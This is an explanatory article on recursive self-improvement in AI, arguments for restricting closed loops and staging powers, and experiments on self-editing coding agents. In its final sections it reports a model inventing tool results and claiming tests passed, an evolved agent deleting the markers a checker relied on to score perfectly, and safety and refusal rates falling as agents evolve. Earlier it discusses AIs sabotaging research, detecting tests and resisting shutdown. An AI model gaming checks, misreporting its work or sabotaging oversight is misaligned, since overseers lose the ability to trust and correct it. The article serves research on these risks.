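# Restricting self-improvement loops in AI systems and granting them greater powers in stages

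## What a self-improvement loop is and what it means to grant powers in stages

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes improvements that increase its own or its successor's ability to make further improvements. For half a century researchers treated it mainly as a thought experiment. At least one leading company now has AI systems write most of its code, and some researchers, companies and governments want to restrain the process before it goes further. One proposal is to forbid or limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs return as inputs that change its later behaviour or abilities. Another is staged exposure, which means giving a system more tools, access, time or authority in steps, each after checks on its behaviour. A developer can adopt either without the other. It could bar a model from any work on its successor but give it a payment card on the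 first day, or it could let a model redesign its own training but give it no access to anything outside the laboratory.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that such a loop could run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or extermination. His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has three steps.

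1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than any human can.
2. If people designed the first such machine, then a better designer than people can design something better still. The machine can therefore build a machine more intelligent than itself.
3. The new machine can do the same again, and so can the one after it. Human ability falls far behind.

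Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Many quotations leave out this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

The philosopher David Chalmers recast the argument as a mathematical induction in *The Singularity* (2010). Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each AIₙ₊₁ is created by AIₙ and exceeds its intelligence by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, the series eventually exceeds any given level of intelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent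 systems.

Recursive self-improvement can explode or level off, depending on whether that thesis holds. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold after 49 steps. In Chalmers's own counterexample, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21 percent, however long the process runs.

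Chalmers replies that the thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system over enough steps. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could use programming ability instead, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. That version is closer to present-day AI than Good's machine, which surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Chalmers also limits his conclusion to a world without "defeaters", including disasters, a lack of motivation and active prevention. A rule against self-improvement loops would be a form of active prevention, so someone can accept all of Good's reasoning and still think that people can stop the process.

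### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer runs for an hour whether the house is cold or hot. Engineers call this an open loop because the temperature of the rooms has no effect on the timer. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature the household has set, and switches the boiler on or off. This closes the loop because the heat from the boiler affects the thermostat, which controls the boiler.

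A language model can learn in either way. In the open case, people write a collection of worked answers and train the model on it once, without using the model's own output. In the closed case, the model might, for example, write twenty answers to each of a thousand mathematics problems. A program marks the answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the correct ones more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. Unlike a thermostat, which pulls the room back towards a fixed temperature, this loop can keep improving the model's ability as long as the marking is sound and the model can still learn from the problems.

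In the debate over AI, a "closed" loop also means one that runs without a person having to approve or correct each cycle. How much human involvement a closed loop can include is less settled. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three degrees. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. The survey reserves "closed" for systems that generate, validate and apply their own improvements with no human review. The difference would matter a good deal in a law. A training run in which software marks a million answers and staff inspect the finished model is closed under the looser definition, but has a human on the loop under the stricter one. Nearly all the work in the survey is of this middle kind.

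How a self-improvement loop judges progress deserves as much attention as the person's role in it. Chen and colleagues use "evaluator" for whatever defines "better", which may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model or a human rater. They call a loop bounded when it improves a system against a fixed, outside evaluator, and open-ended when the system can also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. On their reading of the evidence, self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and degrades where no such check exists. They also cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Developers responded by adding external checks, which in this case made the systems more reliable by giving up some autonomy.

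### Three loops that go by one name

An agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it observe, act and try again until it finishes a task. The harness contains the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the code that determines the next step. An agent can edit its own harness without changing the model, and a person can open and read the edited files. These edits carry over to the next session, unlike a revised answer, which is lost when the session ends.

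A model may instead train on its own output, as in the example of the marked answers. This changes its weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Nobody can tell what the last round of training did just by reading those numbers, so people have to test the model again.

Or a company may use its present models to help build the next one. The models write code, run experiments and analyse results, and their successor then does the same work better. No program rewrites itself here. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a process spread across people, agents, automated tests and computers, and they separate three claims about it that are easy to run together:

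- AI helps with AI research.
- That help produces better AI, which then helps more.
- AI systems do most of the work of each cycle, with limited human direction.

Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. AlphaEvolve, which automatically evaluates a language model's proposals, has improved algorithms and some of the computing infrastructure that AI development relies on, but its objectives and evaluation methods came from outside the system. Faster coding may also not speed up research overall if every experiment still has to wait for scarce computing power.

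A ban on self-modifying code would cover the agent that edits its harness but not the company's loop, because each step in that loop can pass for ordinary software work. A limit on automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to do the work of people who design, train and test models, would cover the company but might miss a small group whose agent rewrites itself on rented machines.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted software by what its changes to itself achieve. Self-modification alters code without improving it. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to evade detection software. Self-improvement makes a program better within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, may find better and better settings, but it remains a genetic algorithm. Returns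 tend to fall off quickly at this level. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

Recursive self-improvement, in Yampolskiy's sense, replaces the method itself more than once, with each version better than the original at producing later versions. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 he knew of no working example. He called improvement by mixed teams of people and AI systems "indirect" recursive improvement, though he doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word while the human members stayed as they were. His levels do not correspond to the three loops, since an agent that rewrites its own code every hour may only be rearranging it.

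### The powers a developer can grant or withhold

What a system can do in the world depends on its abilities and on what its operator connects it to. The main powers are these.

- Tools. A model that only returns text needs somebody to act on it. With an email account or a program that runs code, it acts directly. Permission can be narrower than yes or no, for instance to read a database without changing it.
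- Network access, which decides whether the system can fetch software, send data out or reach other people's machines.
- Money, in the form of a budget, a payment card or credit with a cloud provider. It buys several of the other things on this list, computing power above all.
- Running time, meaning how long an agent may act before a person looks at what it has done.
- Access to training code and weights. An agent that can edit the code for training its successor has a hand in the company's loop. One that can copy weights to an outside machine may put a model beyond its developer's recall.
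- Authority over other agents: to start them, instruct them or approve their work. If one agent approves what another has written, the loop may have closed without anyone deciding to close it.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an operator should justify each grant of authority by the task and the safeguards around it, and should not widen a model's authority just because it has become more capable. A model can recommend a payment without being able to make it. They add that restrictions have to cover indirect routes, because people and other software can carry out a model's suggestions even when the model has no tools of its own. Several approval steps also give less protection if they all rely on the same model or the same data.

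There is a simple formal reason for caution about each grant. Let Π₁ be the set of policies, or courses of action, open to a system before a grant and Π₂ the set afterwards. If the system keeps all its old options at no extra cost, so that Π₁ is contained in Π₂, then the best expected result it can attain is at least as good as before:

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

Here V measures success at whatever objective is under consideration, including a harmful one. Under these assumptions, a new power can increase what a harmful objective could achieve, but never reduce it. The inequality doesn't show whether a trained system pursues such an objective, or whether it would use the extra options effectively if it did.

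### Staged exposure and staged release

Staged release differs from staged exposure in that it changes who may have a model rather than what a system may do. The standard historical example of staged release is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk, so at first it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

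The waiting periods gave OpenAI and others time to watch what people did with the smaller versions of GPT-2. The model wrote text and had no accounts, budget or tools, so there was little question of how it would act on its own. Publication was also irreversible, because OpenAI could not recall a file that thousands of people had downloaded. An operator who practises staged exposure can cancel a system's payment card or cut its connection, but may not be able to undo what the system has already done with them.

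Staged release has another gap, because it governs only how a model reaches the public. A company's self-improvement loop runs on internal deployment, which is the company's use of its own model before or without public release. A developer could release a model to the public with great care after using it for months to help build its successor.

Sienicki and Sienicki compare two intervals: τ_AI, the typical time between important changes in capability reaching deployment, and τ_response, the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. A self-improvement loop could shorten τ_AI. Under staged exposure, a system gets no further powers until the assessment is complete, however fast development is. A τ_AI shorter than τ_response does not by itself prove danger, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. The harder problem for any staged scheme is whether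 a system that behaves well with few powers will still do so when it has many.

By 2026 a rule on self-improvement loops would have applied to work already under way. Chen and colleagues counted fewer than ten papers a quarter in the core part of their collection in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, though their search favoured recent work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that as of May 2026 Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software. Chen and colleagues repeat the figure but decline to use it as evidence, and they point out that outsiders can see only what such companies publish. People still decided which research problems were worth pursuing. The same year Anthropic published measurements of how much AI was speeding up its research, and some people who were building the systems joined calls for an international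 limit on recursive self-improvement.

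## The argument for a moratorium on closed-loop AI

One argument for restricting self-improvement loops comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, and applies to AI systems of any design. Gordon Seidoh Worley set it out in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. He had been making the argument for ten years and does not claim it is original.

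1. An open-loop system can't make itself better at reaching its goal, because it doesn't respond to results.
2. Somebody else has to improve it, and that person has an opportunity to judge whether the improvement is wise.
3. A closed-loop system can measure how well its actions worked and adjust them, without anyone exercising judgement along the way.
4. Open-loop AI is therefore less likely to threaten human survival.

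In Worley's example, an open-loop paperclip machine that makes too few paperclips keeps doing so until an engineer changes it. He also compares a nuclear "dead hand", a device that launches weapons automatically, with a system in which a person makes the final decision to launch.

The second step only gives people an opportunity, which they may waste. An engineer whose job is to raise output might approve every change that raises it. Worley's conclusion allows for this, since he claims only that open-loop AI is less dangerous, not that it is safe.

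### Which systems the moratorium would cover

Worley words the restriction in three ways, and they cover different systems. He would first restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without going through a training process with a human in the loop. Further on he proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems that have no human in the loop, and "especially" on AIs that people use to improve those same AIs or to train others. Read literally, the three wordings sort some common cases like this:

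| System | Changes its behaviour without supervised training | Runs with no human in the loop | Improves itself or trains another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller in a chemical plant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tuning itself counts |
| Chatbot that remembers past conversations | Yes | No, the user reads each reply | No |
| Agent that rewrites its own harness overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained on its own marked answers, which staff inspect at the end | Depends on whether the inspection counts | Depends on the same point | Yes |
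| Company model that drafts training code for its successor, with engineers approving each change | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for AI companies. Worley does not settle whether the exemption for a human in the loop carries over to the third wording. If it does, a company could keep using its models to build their successors as long as engineers approved the changes. Without the exemption, the company would have to stop.

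The second wording is broad enough to cover the chemical plant. In a reply to the post, Jordan Reynolds pointed out that manufacturers have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work on the same principle. Engineers limit how fast, how far and in which direction these systems may adapt. He suggested that rules about humans in the loop should start from that experience. Another reply proposed a narrower definition, under which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the result against some objective is fed back as input. The moratorium would then not cover a chatbot that only rereads its own earlier words.

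Worley lists five problems with his own proposal. No system is truly open-loop, because its outputs affect the world its inputs come from. Two open-loop systems can form a closed one if someone connects them. A system can be open at one level and closed at another, like a language model whose weights stay fixed while its memory changes what it does. A closed-loop AI might look open-loop until it is beyond control. And people will keep improving open-loop AIs, which may become dangerous anyway. Connected systems seem the worst problem for enforcement, since an inspector who examined each model separately would find nothing to forbid.

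One reader called the proposal a non-starter because its safety comes from crippling the AI. Worley did not dispute the description, but replied that most AI safety policies work this way and that a government might deliberately reduce capabilities to make people marginally safer.

Worley also guessed that the moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer". *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives no model or data to support this figure and doesn't estimate the initial risk. If "20% safer" means that the chance of catastrophe falls by a fifth, a 10 percent risk would fall to 8 percent, and a 50 percent risk to 40 percent. The figure is best read as Worley's opinion that a moratorium would help noticeably but leave most of the danger in place.

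### Improvement outruns human checking

Worley explains how a closed loop removes the point at which people would exercise judgement, but says little about why losing that judgement would be so serious. There are four separate arguments for why it would be.

The first builds on Sienicki and Sienicki's comparison between the pace of AI development and the time people need to respond. If a self-improvement loop speeds up development more than it speeds up checking, companies will use more and more capability before anyone has properly checked it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, names three activities that a loop could outpace: technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's efforts to understand and respond.

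Suppose a thorough review takes six weeks and the reviewers handle one model at a time. If the company builds a new generation every six months, they finish each review months before the next model arrives. If it builds one every four weeks, it produces thirteen generations in a year and the reviewers complete eight reviews.

The reviews may also become less reliable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this concern in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he fears that present alignment techniques, which aim to give a model the values its developers intend, may fail once AI systems are much smarter than their supervisors.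 He notes that models can already detect when people are testing them.

The premise most open to doubt is that checking AI systems will stay slow. AI can speed up safety research too, and Anthropic has published an early demonstration in which AI agents beat the company's own baselines on a small safety problem. If checking sped up as much as building, this argument would fail. But people would then rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and might miss any fault the two shared.

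Even if we accept the argument in full, it doesn't require a ban. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also mentions monthly limits on capability growth and enforced pauses at set levels, and either would give the reviewers time to catch up.

### Errors in values compound across generations

The second argument would hold even if every generation took years. It has three premises:

- Each generation of AI shapes the values of the next.
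- No method of passing on values is perfect.
- Each generation starts from what the last one received, faults included.

The conclusion is that a loss too small to notice in one generation can become large over many. If each generation keeps 99 percent of what its predecessor had, the share of the original intention left after 50 generations is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61 percent. Clark makes the same point with a better method. At 99.9 percent accuracy, he calculates, roughly 95 percent remains after 50 generations and about 60 percent after 500. Cutting the error to a tenth buys about ten times as many generations before the same amount is gone.

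The 61 percent could be the share of the intended values that survives, which would make the fiftieth system a diluted version of what people wanted. Or, if 99 percent is the chance that a handover goes entirely right, 61 percent is the chance that all 50 do. That would leave a 39 percent chance of at least one failure, which might be trivial or total.

Either way, the calculation assumes that the losses are independent, so that a bad handover has no effect on the next one. It could therefore overstate or understate the total loss. If every handover damages the same few details, the loss stops once those details are gone. But a successor that no longer accepts correction would make every later loss more likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns of an extreme case, in which a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.

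It also assumes that nobody repairs anything, and here a small change makes a great difference. Let F be the share of the original intention that a generation holds, and let r be the fraction of the missing part that people restore after each handover. Then

Fₙ₊₁ = 0.99 Fₙ + r(1 − 0.99 Fₙ)

With r = 0, this again gives 61 percent. If people restore just a tenth of what is missing in each generation, F levels off at about 92 percent. Finding what is missing is the hard part. People need a record of the original intention that hasn't drifted with the models, and tests that can detect departures from it. A check that compares each model only with its predecessor would pass all 50 generations, since each differs from the last by only 1 percent.

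The 99 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of how well any real method passes on values. The nearest evidence is about passing on knowledge, not values. In a student post sceptical of runaway self-improvement, Arifette and Dabert describe "model collapse": when researchers trained successive language models on text from earlier ones, the models lost information about rare events and the errors grew with each generation. They offer this as a reason to expect self-improvement to stall. It could stall if a model's abilities degraded along with its values. The second argument is concerned with a loop in which tests detect lost abilities but not lost values.

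### People lose the chance to correct

People learn to manage a technology partly by watching it go wrong while the harm is still small, and they can use what they learn only while they can still stop or change the system. The third argument is that a closed loop threatens both the chance to learn from small failures and the ability to correct them, so a mistake people would otherwise have fixed could become permanent.

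The loop threatens the first condition by making bigger jumps in capability between releases. If one model is too weak to do much damage and the next can do a great deal, nobody can learn from the systems that would have come between them. The second condition is at risk if people mistake a closed-loop AI for an open-loop one until it is too late, as in Worley's fourth problem. Clark adds that it could also fail more slowly, because people may lack the intuition to judge the consequences once AI systems help choose the research agenda for their own training. Engineers could keep the formal right to approve every change long after they had stopped understanding the changes.

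A company can break the loop at any point by switching off its own computers. The argument therefore requires the further premise that by the time people see a reason to stop, the system will resist or will have copied itself elsewhere, or the company will depend on it too heavily to shut it down. Dependence is the easiest of these to imagine because it requires no ill intent in the system.

### The loop amplifies other risks and concentrates power

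The fourth argument is that a self-improvement loop makes other dangers of AI worse. Many of these dangers, from cyberattacks to help with weapons, grow with the system's capability, and the loop raises capability across many fields at once. For example, a model that is better at programming is usually better at breaking into computers.

As it stands, this argument counts equally against buying more computers or hiring better researchers. It also leaves out the benefits that grow with capability, including better defences. Someone who accepted it would have a reason to slow AI in general, but no special reason to single out self-improvement loops.

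The argument about power applies to loops in particular. If two companies are on the same path three months apart, and capability doubles every year on some scale, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If a loop cuts the doubling time to two months, the same three months put the leader ahead by a factor of 2.8. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely. The rival may copy the leader's methods or buy access to its models, which would narrow the gap. A moratorium could also concentrate power if the only developers to ignore it were those least concerned about safety.

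### Salib's case that an AI would decline to improve itself

All four arguments assume that the loop will run once it is possible. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions this for loops that an AI would start on its own. He circulated a first draft of his paper in May 2023, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published it a year later. The Institute for Law & AI reposted it in August 2026, but the argument predates that year's AI systems.

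Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual case for AI risk also applies to an AI considering whether to build a better one. People have reason to fear a more capable system because its goals may differ from theirs, almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to align it reliably.

Copying its own goal into the successor may not solve this. Suppose that training rewards the first AI for the paperclips it makes, and the AI gives its successor the same rule. The successor then gets credit only for its own paperclips, and the two compete for steel. The first AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared score. But training may have taught it to value something that only correlated with the score, such as bending metal. The successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting,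 which would be a failure by the first AI's values.

Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in practice. In one experiment that Salib cites, they trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, including those it didn't need.

Salib, posting as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, argued that the problem remains when an AI rewrites its own code instead of building a separate successor, because the rewritten system may not share the original's goals and would then have reason to keep its new ones.

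Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the risk of doing so, and aligning the result. He thinks understanding the risk comes first because it is the easiest. Most people can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AI progress should therefore level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", until somebody solves alignment. The most dangerous orderings are those in which AI learns to align its successors early, but Salib considers these likely only if alignment is much easier than it seems, which would be good news for people too. On the Lawfare podcast, he called the resulting danger "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests.

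Little of Salib's objection applies to loops that companies run, which are the moratorium's main targets. In those loops, managers decide to build the successor, and the model's reluctance matters only if the model can act on it. Salib excludes two such cases from his argument. People might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, which he calls "a serious danger". They might also push AI past human level, for instance by letting millions of human-level copies work together.

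His reasoning could apply to a company's loop in a less reassuring way, because a model with reason to fear its successor also has reason to do the work badly. Salib suggests that AIs might also cooperate to stop human researchers by spoiling their data and adding bugs to their code. He presents this as a possible protection for humanity, but a company could hardly rely on it, since a model that secretly sabotages the company's research has already escaped control.

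Since 2024, models have taken on more of the work that Salib expected them to resist. The Decoder cites an Anthropic test in which models speed up the training program of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. The models did this when asked, but the result doesn't refute Salib, because a faster training program for a small model doesn't threaten them. His later article for AI Frontiers may weaken the argument more. He says there that language models do not pursue the arbitrary, hard-to-understand goals of the classic risk arguments. If a model's goals are ordinary and come from training similar to the next version's, the next version is less of a threat to it.

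### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, challenged Good's conclusion that machine intelligence would leave people far behind in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered at length the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes the essay passage by passage.

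Chollet first denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this use of a trivial result. The theorem averages over every conceivable world, and most of those worlds have no patterns. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably land heads again. Chollet also observed that the AIs of 2017 could do only very narrow tasks, such as playing Go, but general-purpose language models now fix software, reproduce research papers and enter data science competitions.

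He also argues that advances come from civilisation rather than single minds, which is why people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all much alike, so the differences between them are little guide to what a machine could do. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But a program can use the rules of Go to determine immediately who has won, and much scientific research has no such immediate test of success.

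Chollet's strongest argument is that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes a bottleneck. He treats science as the closest thing to a self-improving AI and finds that it advances linearly. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent science but blames human institutions, and he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He suggests that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, experiments might limit progress to 50 times its current speed, which would still transform the field.

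The two positions are closer than the title of Chollet's essay implies. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and objected only to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In December 2024, he said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating after OpenAI's o3 model, as quoted by Simon Willison. That remark was about what AI can do and doesn't change the bottleneck argument.

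Later work has tried to identify the bottlenecks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two: the limited computing power for experiments, and the months it can take to train each new model. It concludes that both would slow progress but that plausible workarounds exist, so AI could still improve dramatically within months. This conclusion comes from a model, and nobody has observed such a loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives more weight to training time. It calculates that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. A compulsory review between generations would prevent that by setting a minimum time for each one. In his response to Clark, the AI researcher Herbie Bradley suggests another obstacle, which is that models may take over junior research work but still lack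 the taste to put together a long research programme.

If the bottlenecks hold, the arguments about speed and concentrated power are much weaker. The compounding argument depends on the number of generations, so slower progress only postpones the damage. The delay is still valuable because it gives people time to make repairs. Fifty generations take fifty years at one a year, but little more than four years at one a month.

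## What happened when coding agents rewrote themselves

Nobody has observed a runaway loop, but researchers have built several small self-improvement loops that keep or discard changes to a harness or a model based on test results. These experiments bear on two assumptions behind the moratorium: that such a loop can work at all, and that safety can decline inside it while ability scores rise.

### From proofs to tests

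In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose formulas refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's overview of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), gives the machine three parts:

- Axioms that describe the hardware, the original software and whatever the designer knows about the environment.
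- A formal goal, or utility function, which the user can choose freely.
- A proof searcher, which generates pairs of programs and proofs until one proof shows that a rewrite will increase utility.

The machine then makes the rewrite. The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite, not just that the new code beats the old. This is why Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal. The machine may even delete its own proof searcher if it can prove that this helps.

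This guarantee is only as good as the goal the user gives the machine. If the user forgets to include obeying a shutdown command in that goal, the machine might prove that it would do better without such a command.

The larger difficulty is finding any proof at all. To prove that a code search tool would help, an agent built on a language model would have to derive from axioms how the model will use the tool on tasks it hasn't seen, and nobody knows how to write such axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider these proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. Whether a tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent working in another. A Gödel machine in this position could search indefinitely for a proof and never change itself.

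### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Archive. The system keeps a collection of agents, including some that score worse than the agents they came from.
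2. Choice of parent. It picks an agent to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
3. Self-edit. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test, proposes a feature to add, and writes that feature into its own code to produce a new agent.
4. Test. The new agent tries ten coding tasks, and those that can still edit code try fifty more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
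5. Selection. The system discards any agent that doesn't run or has lost the ability to edit code. The rest join the archive.

The design relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. That run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. On the 50-task sample that guided the Polyglot search, it had risen from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. Selecting agents by their scores on a small sample partly rewards luck, and nearly a third of the gain on that sample did not appear on the full benchmark.

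The improvements were ordinary engineering. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage, and have a model choose the best of several attempts.

Two comparisons help show whether the loop was recursive. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the editing, progress soon tapered off, which suggests the improved agents were better editors. When they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad edit made later improvement harder. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents, and a system that always built on the top scorer might have missed that path.

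The gains also carried over to other models. When both harnesses ran with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the model used during the search, the original solved 19.0 percent of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The loop had therefore probably not just adapted to the quirks of one model. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent.

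The language model's weights never changed, and neither did the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems that go further, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole lines of descent are. Reviewing a system is harder when its rules for accepting changes can also change.

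### A perfect score without the repair

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. In one log it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had run none of them. This log came from the original model, not from a version the loop had evolved, and was the reason for the experiment.

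To detect the fault, the researchers had the harness add markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. The researchers scored each agent out of 2.0 over three coding tasks. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, after earlier agents in its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the output.

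Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, even though the model could still invent results. The agent had removed the markers that the checker looked for, despite instructions not to change them.

The agent could not see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see that code, so hiding it helped but did not solve the problem. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, since a comment in the edit describes it as a move to a more structured format, but the loop rewarded the result either way. People found the problem because they could inspect the change. A loop that only promoted the highest score would have selected the fake repair over the real one.

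All of this took place in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They warn that a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmark leaves out safety. Finding nothing harmful in the edits also does not show whether an improved agent still refuses requests the original would have refused.

### How refusal and safety scores moved

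Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested that question for four kinds of self-change: to the model's weights, to its memory, to its tools and to its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. They call unintended harmful change "misevolution". They also tried a simple repair for each kind. Some of their results, with higher figures being safer, were:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a simple repair |
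|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Refusal of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Refusal of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools taken from the internet | Refusal of projects with hidden malicious code | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |

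Shao and colleagues studied changes to the weights in models that train on tasks they set themselves. Every model became less safe, even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful, and safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. A separate agent that operates a computer lost its habit of avoiding phishing sites.

The memory result is more surprising because the weights stayed fixed. An agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. When those strategies were in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful requests was 45 percentage points lower, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The baseline agent had no memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learned strategies from the effect of a prompt full of coding advice.

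Memory can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety stayed steady for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. In another case, an agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across these service, sales, medical and finance cases, leading models of 2025 behaved unsafely more than 60 percent of the time with memory, while none of the models tested did so without it. The researchers wrote the memories for most of these cases by hand, so the figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would build up such a record itself.

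After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, the system had learned to write three answers and choose the best, a workflow change that looked harmless. When a request was harmful, however, it often chose the most complete answer. In one example, it chose working code that contacted an attacker's server over a version that only printed a message.

The tool tests have no earlier score for comparison, so they show weak judgement more than decline. Shao and colleagues had agents create a tool for one task and then reuse it in a riskier one. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. The researchers also offered agents popular software projects containing hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused only 7.28 percent of these, but a prompt telling it to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0 percent.

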